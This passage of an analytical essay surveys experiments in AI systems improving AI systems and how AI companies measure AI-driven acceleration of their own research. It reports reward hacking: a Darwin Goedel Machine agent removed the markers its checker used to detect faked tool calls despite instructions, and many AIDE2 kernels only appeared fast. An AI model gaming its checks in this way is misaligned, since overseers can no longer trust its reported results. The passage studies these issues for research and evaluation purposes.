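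Secrecy could explain a flat public record for NanoGPT, since companies would want to keep better training methods to themselves. It is a poor explanation for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. It is more plausible that people have made little effort to use language models on Stockfish, since only one change to its main code credits one. But low effort does not explain NanoGPT's flat record. METR quotes Jerry Tworek, who points out that people have used many tokens on the speedrun with "not much coming out of it yet", even though agents have beaten human results in a separate NanoGPT experiment.

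The number of targets may matter more. A model that solves 9.3% of problems would produce about 370 results from a list of 4,000. With the same chance of a breakthrough in each of seven optimisation series, it would have about an even chance of making none (0.907⁷ ≈ 0.50). Software and mathematics offer many places to look, including some that nobody has searched carefully. In a speedrun, everyone is trying to improve the same short program, which others have already spent years improving.

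## Agents that redesign AI systems, including themselves

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun generally change the training program, time a run, and keep the change if the run was faster. An agent can use the same loop to improve other AI systems or its own code. It proposes a change, runs and scores the changed system, keeps or discards the change, and starts again from whichever version it kept.

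These loops differ in what they change. Changing the scaffold takes the least compute, because a new prompt or tool can be tested without training a model. Changes to the training data, the training method or the model's architecture do require training, often on small models first. Some loops also update the weights of the model that runs them. Loops can also redesign chips or the low-level code that runs on them, which reduces a model's cost without changing what it can do.

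### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach for practical AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a fixed base model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then builds an archive of modified agents:

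1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chances rise with its score and fall with the number of working children it already has. Under a simplified rule that divides the score by one plus the number of children, an agent with a score of 40 and three children has a weight of 10, while one with a score of 30 and no children has a weight of 30.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature, such as a tool that edits a few lines instead of replacing a whole file.
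3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts coding tasks. On SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, every agent gets 10 tasks, working agents get 50 more, and the most promising get 200 in total.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The last rule proved useful. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

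After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. The base model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, so the whole gain came from the scaffold. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The 30-point gain is too large to be explained by luck in selecting the best agent, because the standard error of a score on 200 tasks is about 3.5 points.

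Selection had a more visible effect on Polyglot, a test of programming in several languages. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain almost a third smaller.

The improvements also worked on another benchmark and with a newer base model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. With the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. On SWE-bench, the evolved agent was about as good as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, though some closed systems did better.

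Much of the machine stays fixed, including the base model, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026), a paper on the machine's successor, adds that people also wrote the procedure that turns benchmark logs into instructions for the next change, and that the agents cannot edit it. The design also relies on the assumption that agents that are better at coding tasks are better at modifying themselves. This is plausible for coding, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would not necessarily get better at rewriting its own program.

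The machine also produced a clear case of reward hacking. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked it to stop agents from pretending to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect the pretence, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

### Eight days of rewriting a research agent

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI for improving an agent that does AI research. This inner agent tries to raise a program's score within a fixed dollar budget. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if it leads to solutions that score better on data the inner agent never sees. The inner agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent on the more expensive Claude Opus 4.7.

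In eight days without human intervention, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The seven successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate how often such a loop accepts a change when no proposal is actually better and the scores differ only by luck. The second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. With a starting score and 99 proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is

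1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Two repeats of the AIDE² run kept two and four rewrites, bringing the average across the three runs to 4.3. The 4.2 expected from luck alone is too high, because rewrites that crashed got no score and many others probably made the agent worse. Even so, the number of accepted changes cannot show that the agent improved.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. These cover programming contests (ALE-Bench), Kaggle competitions (MLE-Bench), machine-learning research code (FML-Bench) and a weather model (WeatherBench 2). Higher scores are better, and the ranges are one standard error:

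| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| After seven rewrites | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Weco's human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The evolved agent is a real improvement on the starting agent, but its lead over the human-built agent, the product of two years' work, is smaller than it looks. The two are about equal on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. The evolved agent's lead is clearest on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent is a weak baseline there because it did no better than the starting agent.

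A human engineer might make many of the same changes. At each step, the final agent picks one of five search strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy to improve its best solution. It also summarises its history instead of rereading everything, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more of the budget for new attempts. One of its new rules never affected any choice. Another change repaired a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. The fix was legitimate, but it could also have raised the agent's own grade, so the agent was not fully separate from the system that graded it.

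Reward hacking fell during the run, although nobody had selected for this. In a test on GPU kernels, Srikanth and colleagues counted a kernel as reward hacking if it looked faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up in real training. The rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. With only 38 cases, the difference between 32% and 39% is about three kernels.

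### New architectures, training data and training methods

AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine do not change the base model. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) had agents work on how models are built and trained. In their largest experiment, the agents searched for a better form of attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to earlier ones. In a standard model, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. Linear attention only doubles it, by compressing earlier text into a memory of fixed size. The baseline was DeltaNet, a form of linear attention designed by humans.

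The system started with notes from about 100 papers. In each round, it used these notes and its earlier results to write a new design, trained a tiny model with it and recorded what it had learned. Over 1,773 rounds it produced 1,350 candidates. Promising ones were then tested in larger models with about 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and 105 of them beat DeltaNet.

Xu and colleagues then trained five of the 105 at 1.3 billion parameters. The best scored an average of 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet, while Mamba2, a strong human design, scored 0.34 higher. But most of the benchmarks in that average had also been used to guide the search. The best design gained 1.52 points on those benchmarks and only 0.25 on the six held-out ones, a difference that could plausibly disappear if the training were repeated. On average, the five designs gained about 0.8 points on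 the benchmarks used in the search and 0.3 on the others. Agents can therefore find architectures that compete with good human ones, but the evidence that they find better ones is weak.

The successful designs were not especially original either. Xu and colleagues traced about half of all the candidates to the human papers and classed 10.1% as novel, compared with 6.6% of the 105 successful designs.

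The same system also wrote rules for cleaning training text. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1 across 18 benchmarks, compared with 40.2 for the uncleaned text and 42.4 for DCLM, the best of the human-curated collections. This result looks more useful than the new architectures because the gain is larger and the comparison includes strong alternatives.

In a third experiment, the system modified GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning for language models. The best new version raised a model's MATH-500 score from 82.0% to 85.6%. The largest reported gain, from 67.5% to 80% on the AMC competition, probably represents only five more problems solved, since all the AMC scores are multiples of 2.5, which suggests a test of 40 problems. Mathematics benchmarks had also guided the search for the new method.

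### A faster kernel for Gemini

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, works on low-level code, among other things. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. One target was a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's own training. AlphaEvolve found a rule for splitting large multiplications into pieces that suit the chip, which made the kernel 23% faster on average than it was with the existing rule, written by experts. Novikov and colleagues used half of the matrix shapes they had collected to search for the rule and the other half to check that it worked generally.

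The new kernel runs 1.23 times as fast as the old one and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. That speedup saves about 19% of the kernel's running time, so the kernel would have to take up about 5% of training to account for the 1%. Even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%. To halve the training time, Google would need about 69 successive savings of 1%, most of them from other parts of the system. But 1% of a very expensive training run is still worth a lot of money, and Google used the kernel to train a leading model.

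### A model that trains on its own teamwork

Multi-Agent Self-Supervision updates the weights of the model that designs and runs the research workflow. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. For a given research task, the model designs a workflow that assigns roles to several copies of itself and specifies what information they pass to each other. It then runs the workflow, compares the result with its previous best and revises the design. After this search, the model trains on records of its best runs, and the new version starts the next cycle.

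The first cycle used 119 records from eight tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. Training took about 19 hours on six GPUs, or 114 GPU-hours, but this excludes searching for workflows and producing the records.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the results on three tasks not used in training. They preferred the trained model's work to the original's 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two. This is a large change, but three tasks are a small sample. Gains on public benchmarks were uneven. The score on ScienceAgentBench rose from about 29% to 32%, while the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, a drop within the margin of error. The trained model also used fewer words, and on four research benchmarks its score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original's.

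### Has the improver improved?

All five systems produce something better than they started with. Recursion also requires the improver to get better, and the systems differ in whether it can change at all:

| System | What proposes the changes | Does the proposer change during the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding agents from the archive | Yes, apart from the parts that people fixed |
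| AIDE², eight-day run | Weco's human-built agent | No |
| ASI-Evolve | A fixed set of agents | Only its stored notes and results |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini models inside a fixed search program | No |
| Multi-Agent Self-Supervision | The model in training | Yes, after each cycle |

Srikanth and colleagues call the eight-day run recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. But the human-built agent, rather than any accepted version, wrote all 99 rewrites. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) uses Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "non-recursive optimization" for cases like this, in which one component optimizes another.

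Even when the improver changes, rising scores cannot show that it got better at making improvements. Suppose an agent rewrites itself and its score rises from 20% to 40% in the first week, then from 40% to 45% in the second. Its ability to improve itself may have declined, or the remaining problems may be harder. A fixed improver can also speed up because it has reached a system that is easier to improve. Chen and colleagues prove that if each version of the system is paired only with its own improver, no amount of data from such runs can distinguish between these explanations.

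A swap test compares the old and new improvers by having them work on identical copies of a third system with the same budget. If the old improver typically raises the system's score on fresh tasks from 30% to 36% and the new one raises it to 40%, the new one is better at improving. To show acceleration, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the advantage keeps growing.

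This differs from a more common comparison, which the Darwin Gödel Machine study also ran. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with the original agent making every modification, and progress soon tapered off. This shows that letting the improver change during a run helps. But the two runs produced different intermediate agents, so the result does not show how early and late improvers would compare from the same starting point.

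### The few studies that ran the test

Chen and colleagues reviewed 114 studies of self-improving systems dated up to October 2026. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four gave the old and new improvers the same starting material and a matched budget. The exact count depends on judgement. Two independent codings agreed 72% of the time on whether a study had made a matched, partial or no comparison, though half of the disagreements were only about whether the budgets matched. Few studies repeated the whole process. Of the 90 that described their own systems as recursive, 22% properly tested the results of two or more runs.

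Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test, which they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first half of the eight-day run and made it the outer agent. They then compared how well it and the human-built agent that had driven the original run could improve the same inner agent. After 50 steps, the average grades were 0.780 for the new outer agent and 0.782 for the old one. The new agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the old one after about 40, which hints at faster progress. But each agent had only three runs, and they consider the result inconclusive. Even if the two agents were equally good, all three of the new agent's runs would beat all three of the old one's by chance once in 20 tries.

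Lee and colleagues report a more encouraging result in Multi-Agent Self-Supervision. They had the original model carry out workflows designed by itself and by a version of it that had been trained once. The trained model's workflows won 64% of the comparisons. When each model carried out its own workflows, the trained model won 80%, so its advantage came partly from designing better workflows and partly from carrying them out better.

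This is close to a swap test but has two weaknesses. The trained model had already learned from eight of the 12 tasks, so it may have remembered what worked on them. It had also developed its workflows from its own attempts to carry them out, which gave it better material to learn from during the search. A stricter test would use only new tasks and have both models develop workflows for the same third model from the start.

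In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues describe the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can also edit the procedure that produces its changes. They evolved agents on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then had those agents build new agents for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The evolved agents did this well, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that modifies agents, so it is less likely that they had only learned their original tasks. Zhang and colleagues say the work does not establish self-accelerating improvement.

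### No reliable acceleration yet

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Hao Wu and colleagues, concluded in September 2026 that existing studies had not shown reliably accelerating self-improvement, and the later evidence does not overturn this. Lee and colleagues found a larger gain in the second cycle than in the first. The second model beat the first in 60.8% of judgements, whereas the first had beaten the original in 53.9%. But two cycles on three test tasks cannot establish a trend, and Lee and colleagues tested workflow design on a common model only for the first cycle.

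This conclusion should offer little reassurance, though, because researchers have run few tests that could detect acceleration. A swap test requires many complete runs of an already expensive process, and Srikanth and colleagues describe the cost of a decisive version as prohibitive. Most of the published systems also keep the base model fixed, which limits how much they can improve. A company that can train large models and repeat the loop many times might get different results and not publish them.

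A better-supported conclusion is that agents can usefully improve AI systems at every level from prompts to kernels, at least when a program or another model can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² among experiments on verifiable tasks. In all of these systems, people chose what to improve and how to measure it. Agents may do much worse without a measure. InnovationEval suggests that even with one, they still find it hard to invent a new training method.

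### Where AgentRxiv fits

AgentRxiv's agents changed only a small part of the scaffold, namely how a program prompts GPT-4o mini and combines its answers, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also rebuilt their tools. Scaffold changes can matter a great deal. In Srikanth and colleagues' tests on ALE-Bench, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the evolved scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the original scaffold and the same budget. On MLE-Bench, however, the evolved scaffold gave Fable 5 no clear benefit, perhaps because a better model already does what the scaffold was designed to make it do.

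The agents also did not improve themselves. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes ordinary automated research as ending with the agent unchanged: "the agent ends the run as it started". The same is true of AgentRxiv, except that its library grows. Schmidgall and Moor compared laboratories with and without access to earlier agent papers, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine was compared with a fixed modifier. Their comparison suggests that a growing library helps during a search, but not that a laboratory with a full library has become better at AI research in general.

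It would take few resources to test whether the agents learned something about designing prompts that is useful beyond MATH-500. One group of laboratories would start with the finished library and another with an equal number of ordinary papers, and both would try to improve a different model on a different subject. If the first group did better, that would show that the agents had learned something that transfers.

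Schmidgall and Moor are right that agents may help design future AI systems, but AlphaEvolve is much better evidence for this than their own AgentRxiv. AlphaEvolve's kernel made a real model cheaper to train, while AgentRxiv's best prompt raised the score of a small model that its users could soon replace with a better one.

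## What AI companies measure in their own research

The companies that train the leading models can run improvement loops that few outside researchers can afford. In 2026, two of them published figures on how much AI contributes to their own work. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* in September and a second *Research acceleration* report in November. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September.

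AI companies measure four aspects of their own research. Inputs include spending on agents and the hours the agents run. Activity is the work people and agents do, such as writing code and running experiments. Task success is how often an agent achieves what a researcher asked for. Research results are better models, or ideas that lead to them.

| Kind of figure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
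| Inputs | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (August); median use worth $2,400 a day (October) | – |
| Activity | Record number of experiments per experimenter (August) | Claude led 26% of research and development work (August) |
| Task success | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks done unaided (October) | 76% of the hardest open-ended tasks (May) |
| Research results | People credited with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra | Models improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, by an outside estimate |

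A rise in one of these measures may not raise the next. A researcher who assigns four agents to the same bug uses four times the agent hours but still gets one fix. Agents that write twice as much code may only lengthen the queue for review, and according to The Decoder, human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Extra experiments add little if they test worse ideas, and an agent can complete a hundred tasks for a project that is never used in a model.

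### Agent hours and what they cost

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Before June, the ratio had been below one. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher for October, though OpenAI may not have calculated the two figures in the same way.

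According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many people they could replace. It is not the number of extra researchers, because an agent can run all night on a task that fails.

Spending rose even faster. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that heavy users spend up to $23,000 a day. These figures are based on the list prices a customer would pay, not OpenAI's own costs. They also depend on the choice of model, since switching to one that costs twice as much per token doubles the figure even if the agents do the same work.

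Total computation can stay almost level while the research it supports changes. On 7 August, OpenAI limited where staff could run its Astra model after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, computation for Astra-class models, the newest, fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed. Computation for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that drop. These percentages imply that total computation fell by only about 2%.

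### More experiments and fewer questions

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level in August 2026, in records that start in January 2025. Codex use rose as well, but the company also had much more computing power, and either change could explain the increase in experiments.

A decline in requests for help is more persuasive, because people would have little reason to stop asking their colleagues if the agents' answers did not work. OpenAI's researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by people. Attendance also fell at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

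OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the output was code. By August output had grown in every category, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Kirgis and colleagues found in their shadow evaluations that agents were weakest at this kind of planning.

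### How OpenAI judges success

To measure task success, OpenAI has another AI agent classify the researchers' sessions. The analysis groups tasks by the estimated time a person would need and counts only those where the classifier can establish what happened. The September report gives trends up to July and notes that agents still needed a lot of steering. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

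The November figures include only work that agents finished without anyone stepping in. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that serves a finished model to users.

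Leaving out unclear outcomes could bias these rates. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, the classifier can determine the outcome of 70, and 32 of those succeeded. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%, depending on the other 30. Agents may well do worse on those 30, because tasks with unclear outcomes often have unclear goals.

The success rate could also rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers delegate different tasks. For example, if agents consistently succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of inference coding, and researchers delegate nothing else, then increasing monitoring from 10% of tasks to 40% raises overall success from 30% to 47%. These shares are invented, but monitoring did grow quickly at OpenAI between January and August. The company acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed, and The Rundown AI notes that better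 choices about what to delegate could explain part of the gain. The success rate can also understate how much agents have improved if researchers trust them with harder work over time.

OpenAI could separate these effects by giving October's agents a fixed sample of March's tasks. With less work, it could calculate the success rate for each type of task and weight those rates by each type's share of March's tasks.

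If the doubling is mostly real, it could make agents worth using for tasks where they previously saved almost no time. For example, a task might take a researcher three hours by hand, or ten minutes to describe to an agent and 30 minutes to check. If the researcher delegates it and redoes every failure by hand, the average time is 179 minutes at March's 23% success rate, which saves one minute. At October's 46%, the average is 137 minutes, which saves almost a quarter of the time. If checking takes 75 minutes instead of 30, delegating saves no time even at the higher rate.

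### The research intern

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set in October 2025. The company defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

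Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and graded its own result. The definition is also easy to satisfy, because it requires only that the system "can" do such tasks, without specifying how often. A month after the announcement, agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of the tasks that take a person four to eight hours. This does not contradict the claim, since an intern may get help, but the agents were still far from reliably completing a three-day project alone.

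### What OpenAI's researchers say

In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless AI-generated work that others have to sort through. They said people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

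The comment about pretraining may be the most important in the report, because it concerns the design of a leading model rather than the engineering around it. But it is a recollection, and "helped to generate" could mean either that an agent proposed the idea or that it ran the experiment that gave a person the idea.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. Taken literally, this means six people with agents do as much work as ten without, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (10 / 6). The real figure would be lower if a team's output grows more slowly than its size, as it usually does. Even so, people probably answer more carefully when asked what they would give up than when asked to estimate their own speed-up.

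### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic's June report covers topics ranging from code to research judgement. Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. gentic.news reports that Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points. That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 46% because the companies use different tasks and may define success differently.

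In one experiment, Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the researcher had. The score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The Next Web describes this as how often Claude "matched" the human's judgement, while gentic.news writes that it "beat" the human's choice. If Claude beat the researchers 64% of the time, it had better judgement at those moments, whereas a 64% rate of agreement would show no advantage. "Beat" fits the purpose of the experiment better. But a moment may look difficult because the researcher chose badly, which would make the human easier to beat.

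In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the level of automation on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5).

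No category reached full autonomy, but more than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above. The index weights tasks by human working time, so it measures how work is divided but doesn't account for how much each part matters. For example, a one-hour decision to abandon a training run may matter more than weeks of debugging.

A scale with steps can also make gradual change look sudden. Suppose Claude did 45% of a typical debugging task in February and 55% in August. If Claude must do "most of the task" to count as leading it, debugging counts as 0% Claude-led in February and 100% in August. The rise from 1% to 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold.

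Using Claude to rate Claude's work is an obvious weakness, although it allows thousands of tasks to be assessed. The raters could be biased in either direction, or could mistake unfinished work for finished work because of confident wording in the log. A good check would be to have people outside the company rate a random sample without seeing Claude's scores. The method may be better than OpenAI's in one respect. If Anthropic applied the same July list to both months, a changing mix of tasks cannot explain the rise.

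### People misjudge their own speed-up

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about AI in August 2025. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, according to gentic.news. Cotra (2026) recounts in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November, staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about 12 times.

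A randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 shows why such estimates need checking. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown finding is out of date, since those developers used tools from early 2025. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges extended to a 9% slowdown. The follow-up probably underestimated the benefit, because many developers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and those are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most. Task times are also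 hard to measure when a developer runs several agents at once.

Participants in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119 / 80). If an estimated fourfold speed-up were too high by the same factor, the true speed-up would be about 2.7, which is still large. But self-estimates can also mislead because AI changes what people choose to do, a problem the trial avoided by fixing the tasks in advance. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this objection to both estimated speed-ups and the fraction of work done by AI.

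Suppose an engineer has to build a feature that would take six hours by hand but takes four with an agent. The engineer spends the other four hours of the day having the agent make charts that would have taken 26 hours by hand, and that nobody would otherwise have made. The day's output would have taken 32 hours by hand, so the engineer truthfully reports a fourfold speed-up, although the speed-up on the feature, the work that mattered, was 1.5-fold.

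The share of code that AI writes has the same problem. A post on the Redwood Research blog guessed that even when AI writes 90% of the code, engineers may be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Anthropic's August risk report is consistent with this. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the report said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code and that research was significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe research was twice as fast as it would be without AI.

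### Whether the models are improving faster

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on research results. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 until then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other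 companies' models gave 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that growth in training computation does not explain the faster rise in scores. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The pace is 1.9 times its earlier level, so by this estimate AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR thinks that other factors probably contributed more in late 2025.

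This evidence is much more relevant than a count of agent hours, but it is not experimental, because nobody can observe Anthropic over the same year without Claude. The index also consists largely of well-defined tasks, so faster growth on it may not mean equally fast growth in open-ended research ability. METR's figure and the staff's estimate of 12 may be consistent, because progress depends on more than researchers' labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, argues that labour would have to speed up roughly tenfold to double the pace of progress. That is close to the staff's estimate, which is suggestive, although both numbers are very rough.

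### What outsiders cannot see, and who benefits

AI companies can test models that they have not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results of Anthropic's released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged. Scores from unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. Companies also know which experiments failed, how much computation each result took and which ideas went into a model. They could use those records to check whether an agent's suggestion improved a training run, which no public benchmark can show.

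METR saw some of this material, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark estimate but must largely trust METR on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of Claude. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased its conclusion.

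Both companies have reasons to want a high number. They sell the agents whose usefulness they measure, and OpenAI cites its research figures in an essay about earning more revenue as customers use its products more. A high number also supports political arguments that both companies have made. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules when the company published its September figures.

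Anthropic also has a reason to prefer a low estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. Its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as AI roughly doubling the earlier pace of progress. Before its share offering, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

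## Would automated research make AI progress accelerate?

By METR's estimate, Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as they used to. That could be a one-time increase to a new steady pace, or the start of a process in which each gain brings the next one sooner. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumed the second. Economists have since tried to work out what conditions would produce it.

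### The work that stays with people

Suppose a research project takes ten months, five for coding and five for deciding what to try. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 months, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. The general formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI speeds up a share p of the original working time by a factor of s, the whole goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. For example, if AI makes 90% of the work ten times as fast, the whole goes 5.3 times as fast. Even if the automated part took no time, the speed-up could not exceed 10, or 2 if AI automated only half of the work. If the 26% of research and development that Claude led at Anthropic in August had taken no time, and AI had not helped with anything else, research would have gone 1.35 times as fast.

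The formula assumes that a project always needs the same tasks in the same proportions, but researchers can rearrange their work. When experiments become very easy to run, a researcher can run fifty of them instead of spending a week choosing the best one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes this in a model of AI research, with a number for how easily one task can substitute for another. At zero, no rearranging is possible and the limits are again 2 and 10. At 0.61, a value from one of Epoch AI's economic models, they rise to about 6 and 370. Research would approach these limits only with practically unlimited AI labour, but they show that "people still do the last 10%" is a weak argument against a large speed-up unless that 10% is very hard to work around.

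### When one improvement pays for the next

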